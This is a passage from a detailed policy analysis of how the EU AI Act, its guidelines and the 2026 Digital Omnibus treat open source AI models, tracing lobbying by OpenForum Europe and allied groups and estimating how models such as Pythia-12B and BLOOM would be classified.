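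The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, signed a letter supporting Spain's plan (Open Markets Institute, *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*, 2023). Mozilla Foundation suggested combining tiers with waivers, so that a small company or research non-profit releasing an advanced open model could apply to be excused from some duties. Authorities could then have judged each case, but applicants would have needed time and legal help to apply.

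On 1 December, Stanford CRFM published the most detailed alternative. Its first tier consisted of registration and a public transparency report, and the researchers judged that most items in the report would cost very little. Their estimate excluded legal staff, which volunteer groups are especially likely to lack. They also supported exempting students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups but did not work out the details.

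Stanford's upper tier depended on a model's demonstrated impact, such as the number of applications or people using it. Use is hard to count for an open model because anyone can download it and run it privately. The researchers suggested requiring developers of AI products to declare which models they had built on.

### The December deal

EU ambassadors approved a revised negotiating mandate for Spain on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate*. The final trilogue began five days later.

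By 7 December, the negotiators had a provisional agreement on general-purpose models. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) quotes a Euractiv report on the compromise. All models would have transparency duties. Those trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) would automatically count as "systemic" and have additional duties. The AI Office could also classify other models as systemic, using criteria such as their number of business users.

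Open source models with public parameters would be exempt from most of the rules. Their developers would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and would keep their responsibilities towards companies that built on the models. Systemic models would have the additional duties whether or not they were open.

The institutions reached political agreement on the whole Act on 8 December. Two days later, *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023) welcomed the deal as extremely important but criticised its treatment of foundation models and open source.

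## What the final AI Act gave the coalition, and OpenForum Europe's later work

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It has separate exemptions for openly licensed systems and openly licensed models, so a developer who publishes both a chatbot and the model behind it has to check two sets of rules.

### The exemptions in the enacted law

Article 2(12), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems released under free and open source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk, use a practice banned by Article 5 or have transparency duties under Article 50. Chatbots are therefore still covered, as they were in Parliament's draft of March 2023, which had the same three exceptions. The law firm Orrick called the exemption "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024).

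Models come under Article 53. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model must:

- (a) keep technical documentation, including the training process and test results, for the authorities;
- (b) give companies that build on the model information about its capabilities and limitations;
- (c) have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
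- (d) publish a summary of the content used for training.

Article 53(2) lifts duties (a) and (b) for open models. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and its developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. Article 54(6) also frees qualifying developers outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it. The copyright policy and training summary are still required because, as *Recital 104* explains, an open release does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how it respected copyright.

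The final Act kept the December threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk. These models get no open source exemption, even if anyone can download their weights. Their providers must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

Recital 103 also excludes components that developers sell or otherwise monetise from the exemption, and it lists almost the same signs of commercial activity as the March 2023 draft. Simply posting a component in an open repository does not count as monetisation. The limit appears only in the recital, as Articles 2(12) and 53(2) do not mention payment.

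Article 25(4) makes the AI Act less generous to open models than it looks. It requires a company that builds a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and help it needs. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists relief from this requirement among the Act's four open source exemptions, but the European Commission's *Recital 89* confirms that the relief is for tools and components "other than general-purpose AI models". The developer of an open GPAI model need not write documentation for companies in general. Read literally, though, the Act still requires a written agreement with each company that uses the model in a high-risk system, even if the developer may not know the company exists.

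### The five requests and the result

| Request of July 2023 | Enacted rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | The articles have no definition; recital 103 lists software, data, models, tools, services and processes | Partly met |
| Keep joint development and public repositories outside the Act, and free open source suppliers from helping companies that build on their work | Article 25(4) frees suppliers of open tools and components, but not of GPAI models; posting in a repository is not in itself monetisation | Partly met |
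| Keep the AI Office and have it work with open source developers | The AI Office supervises GPAI models; an open source group helped draft the Code of Practice | Largely met |
| Allow limited real-world testing under the research exemption | Article 2(8) excludes real-world testing from that exemption | Refused |
| Set proportional requirements for foundation models | Basic duties for all GPAI models, fewer for open ones, more for those with systemic risk | Met, with lighter duties for open models than the coalition had proposed |

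The coalition got less on repositories than Parliament had offered in June 2023. Parliament's recital stated that posting a component was not placing it on the market, while the final recital covers only whether posting makes money. The Act also counts someone who supplies a model free of charge as a provider, and Article 53(2) would have little purpose if free releases were outside the Act. The April letter's main request, that non-commercial developers of open models have no duties, therefore failed.

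The refusal on testing probably matters less than the coalition feared, because a public demo of an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk. The main duties are to tell users that they are dealing with AI and to mark generated content.

On the fifth request, the Act was more favorable to open developers than the coalition's own proposal. In July the coalition had accepted that every foundation model should have duties on risk reduction, data governance, documentation and safeguards against illegal output. The Act requires none of these from providers of open GPAI models without systemic risk, although it does require a copyright policy, which the coalition had not proposed. The Act also reserves the upper tier for models with systemic risk, whereas the coalition would have included every commercially deployed model.

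### Did the coalition cause this?

In its *2023 annual report*, Open Future lists among the year's achievements that it "established a coalition" on open source AI. It also says the July paper had a "significant impact" because the Act adopted "the tiered approach we proposed".

In Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), published six days after the December deal, co-director Paul Keller agreed that the tiers in the compromise text were very similar to the coalition's. But he objected to the separate exemption for open models that the negotiators had added. Good open source projects document their work anyway, he argued, so the exemption would save them little work. A company that wanted to avoid documentation, however, could release its model under an open licence and end up less transparent than a company with a closed model. Keller wanted to limit the exemption to systems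 and let the tiers determine the duties of models.

The incentive Keller described is probably weak for a company that sells access to its model, since it would have to release the weights to avoid some documentation requirements. It is stronger for companies like Meta that already publish their weights. The requirement to publish information on usage replaces part of the waived documentation, but not the account of training and testing that authorities could otherwise request.

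The annual report claims credit without mentioning this objection or citing any meeting, amendment or negotiator connecting the July paper to the final text. The coalition published its two tiers about two months before the Commission suggested two of its own, so influence is possible. But Spain and others also proposed tiers, and the Act's threshold is much closer to Spain's proposed threshold, which was based on computing power, than to the coalition's test of commercial deployment.

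### The Code of Practice

There is better evidence of influence in a later dispute. The Act provides for a voluntary Code of Practice, which GPAI providers can follow to show compliance until formal standards are ready. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) applied in August 2024 to help draft it.

According to the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules*, early drafts of the Code required developers to have an acceptable use policy and to prohibit certain uses of their models. An open source licence has to permit every use, so a developer could not have followed the Code and remained open source. OSI also argued that nobody could enforce the restrictions.

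OSI raised the problem after the first draft and saw no improvement in the second. OSI and "like-minded organizations" then wrote to the chairs of the drafting groups. The third draft, released on 11 March 2025, made the use policy optional and exempted open source models from the prohibition. This correction followed a specific objection, which is stronger evidence of influence than a general similarity between two plans. However, the account comes from OSI itself, and others may have made the same complaint.

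OSI does not name the organisations that joined its letter, so it is unclear whether OFE signed. OFE welcomed the third draft in its explainer *Understanding the AI Act & Open Source*, published on 1 April 2025. It identified the two changes but did not claim credit for either. The copyright part now stated that the measure did not apply to models under a free and open source licence. In the transparency part, "none exists" became an acceptable answer to the question about a use policy.

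Article 53(2) exempts many open models from the documentation that this part of the Code covers. The transparency change therefore matters more for open models that don't get the exemption, either because they are classed as having systemic risk or because their developers charge for them.

The explainer is an introduction for open source developers and contains little lobbying. It quotes Article 2(12) and the limit on monetised components, but refers to the relief for GPAI models only through the recitals and does not mention Article 53(2). Its main policy argument is about harmonised standards, the technical instructions that European standards bodies write for complying with EU laws. Unlike the Code, these standards give companies that follow them a legal presumption of compliance. OpenForum Europe thought they could be the Act's most consequential instrument and wanted people with open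 source expertise to help write them, so that the procedures would not conflict with open licences or business models.

### Which licences count as open source?

Nine days after OFE published its explainer, 31 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission about companies that call restricted models open source. The signatories included Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Sergey Lagodinsky, three of the four addressees of the April 2023 letter from OFE and its allies. The fourth, Dragoş Tudorache, did not sign.

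The letter, published as the Open Source Initiative's *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), was mainly about Meta's Llama models. Meta prohibited people from using Llama to train other AI systems, and required developers of highly successful products built on it to negotiate a special licence. The members also complained that such companies withheld code and information about training data, which left smaller firms unable to assess the risks of building on their models. They asked the Commission to state that these systems were not open source under the Act. They said Parliament had meant the exemption for systems that anyone could use "without restrictions on user or use case".

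The European Commission answered much of this in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, prohibits redistribution, or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. The last condition would exclude Llama's terms as the members described them. But the Commission did not require developers to publish their training data or code to qualify.

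The guidelines also limit how providers can make money from an exempt model. A model loses the exemption if commercial users have to pay for it, if it does not work without paid support, or if it is available only on the provider's own site and users there must pay a fee or view paid advertisements. Providers can still sell optional services and premium versions as long as the model itself remains free. This helps companies such as Hugging Face that release open models and sell other services.

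### Pythia and BLOOM as test cases

The guidelines make it possible to estimate how the Act would treat the kind of models that the coalition wanted to protect. The Commission considers a model general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For many language models, a good approximation of this training compute is

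C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed in training.

EleutherAI trained Pythia-12B on about 300 billion tokens. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and saw about 366 billion tokens. If their developers released them today, the results would be:

| Model | Estimated compute | Compared with 10²³ (GPAI) | Compared with 10²⁵ (systemic risk) |
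|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 2.2 × 10²² | About a fifth | About 0.2% |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | About four times | About 4% |

Pythia-12B would probably have no duties as a GPAI model. All 16 Pythia models together needed about 9 × 10²² operations, which is below the Commission's threshold, so none of the nearly 2,500 registrations that the April signatories warned about would be required. The Commission changed the threshold after a public consultation, and the reason it gave fits Pythia well. Its earlier examples had included smaller models that academics and non-profits trained purely for research, and it decided that these were not representative of what the Act should cover.

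This result is not certain. The threshold is only indicative, and a model below it can still count if it performs an unusually wide range of tasks. A recital of the Act also suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data are general, which could include Pythia-12B. The guidelines describe how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

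BLOOM would very probably be a GPAI model without systemic risk. Its provider's duties would then depend on the model's licence. The licence lets anyone use, modify and share the model for free, but it prohibits certain uses, including giving medical advice, predicting crime for law enforcement, and generating text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Anyone who shares the model must pass on these restrictions.

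The guidelines do not settle whether BLOOM qualifies. One paragraph allows no restrictions on use except those ensuring attribution and distribution under comparable terms, which would disqualify BLOOM. A later paragraph allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and non-discriminatory. BLOOM's ban on predicting crime fits this description fairly well. Its ban on medical advice is broader and could be disproportionate, and its disclosure rule applies to every use, however harmless.

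If the licence qualified, BLOOM's provider would need only the copyright policy and training summary. Otherwise it would also have to prepare documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. BLOOM would fail the test in the members' letter, which allowed no restrictions on use. OSI's definition of open source has a similar rule. The European Commission was more flexible, but a developer who wants to be certain of the exemption should choose a licence without use restrictions.

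People who adapt an open model become providers of a GPAI model only if the adaptation takes a large amount of computing compared with the original training, and the Commission expected few to reach that level. Even then, their duties cover only what they changed.

### The Act after the 2026 Omnibus

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to make the Act simpler to apply. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Official Journal of the European Union published the final text as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

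The Omnibus left Articles 2(12) and 53(2) unchanged. It rewrote part of Article 25(4) but kept the relief for open tools and components, which still excludes GPAI models. The largest change for companies that build on open models is a delay to the main requirements for high-risk AI. Those for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

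One change is stricter. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider violates the ban if the system is intended for this, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification and reasonable safeguards are missing. The ban applies to open source systems too, because Article 2(12) does not exempt systems that fall under Article 5.

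This is difficult for developers of open image generators, whose safeguards users can remove. A recital says that when people get around a provider's safeguards, the steps the provider must take should be reasonable given how it released the system, and mentions "open-source releases" as an example. That helps, but the recital does not specify how hard a safeguard must be to remove before its removal counts as a "significant technical modification".

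Also since 2 December, providers of generative systems already on the market before August 2026 have had to mark their output in a machine-readable way (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This duty comes from Article 50, so it applies to open systems too.

The rules for GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as BLOOM, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

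### OFE in 2026

OFE's recent work has been on open source policy more broadly. On 3 February 2026, it made a submission for the EU's planned strategy on open digital ecosystems. After the Commission published its Open Source Strategy on 3 June, OFE compared its recommendations with the Commission's chosen actions and set out a vision that went "beyond an Open Source Strategy". It later welcomed Commission proposals on public procurement and on the EU's system for making standards, the subject it had stressed in its explainer on the AI Act. It is unclear whether OFE took a public position on the GPAI guidelines or the Omnibus.
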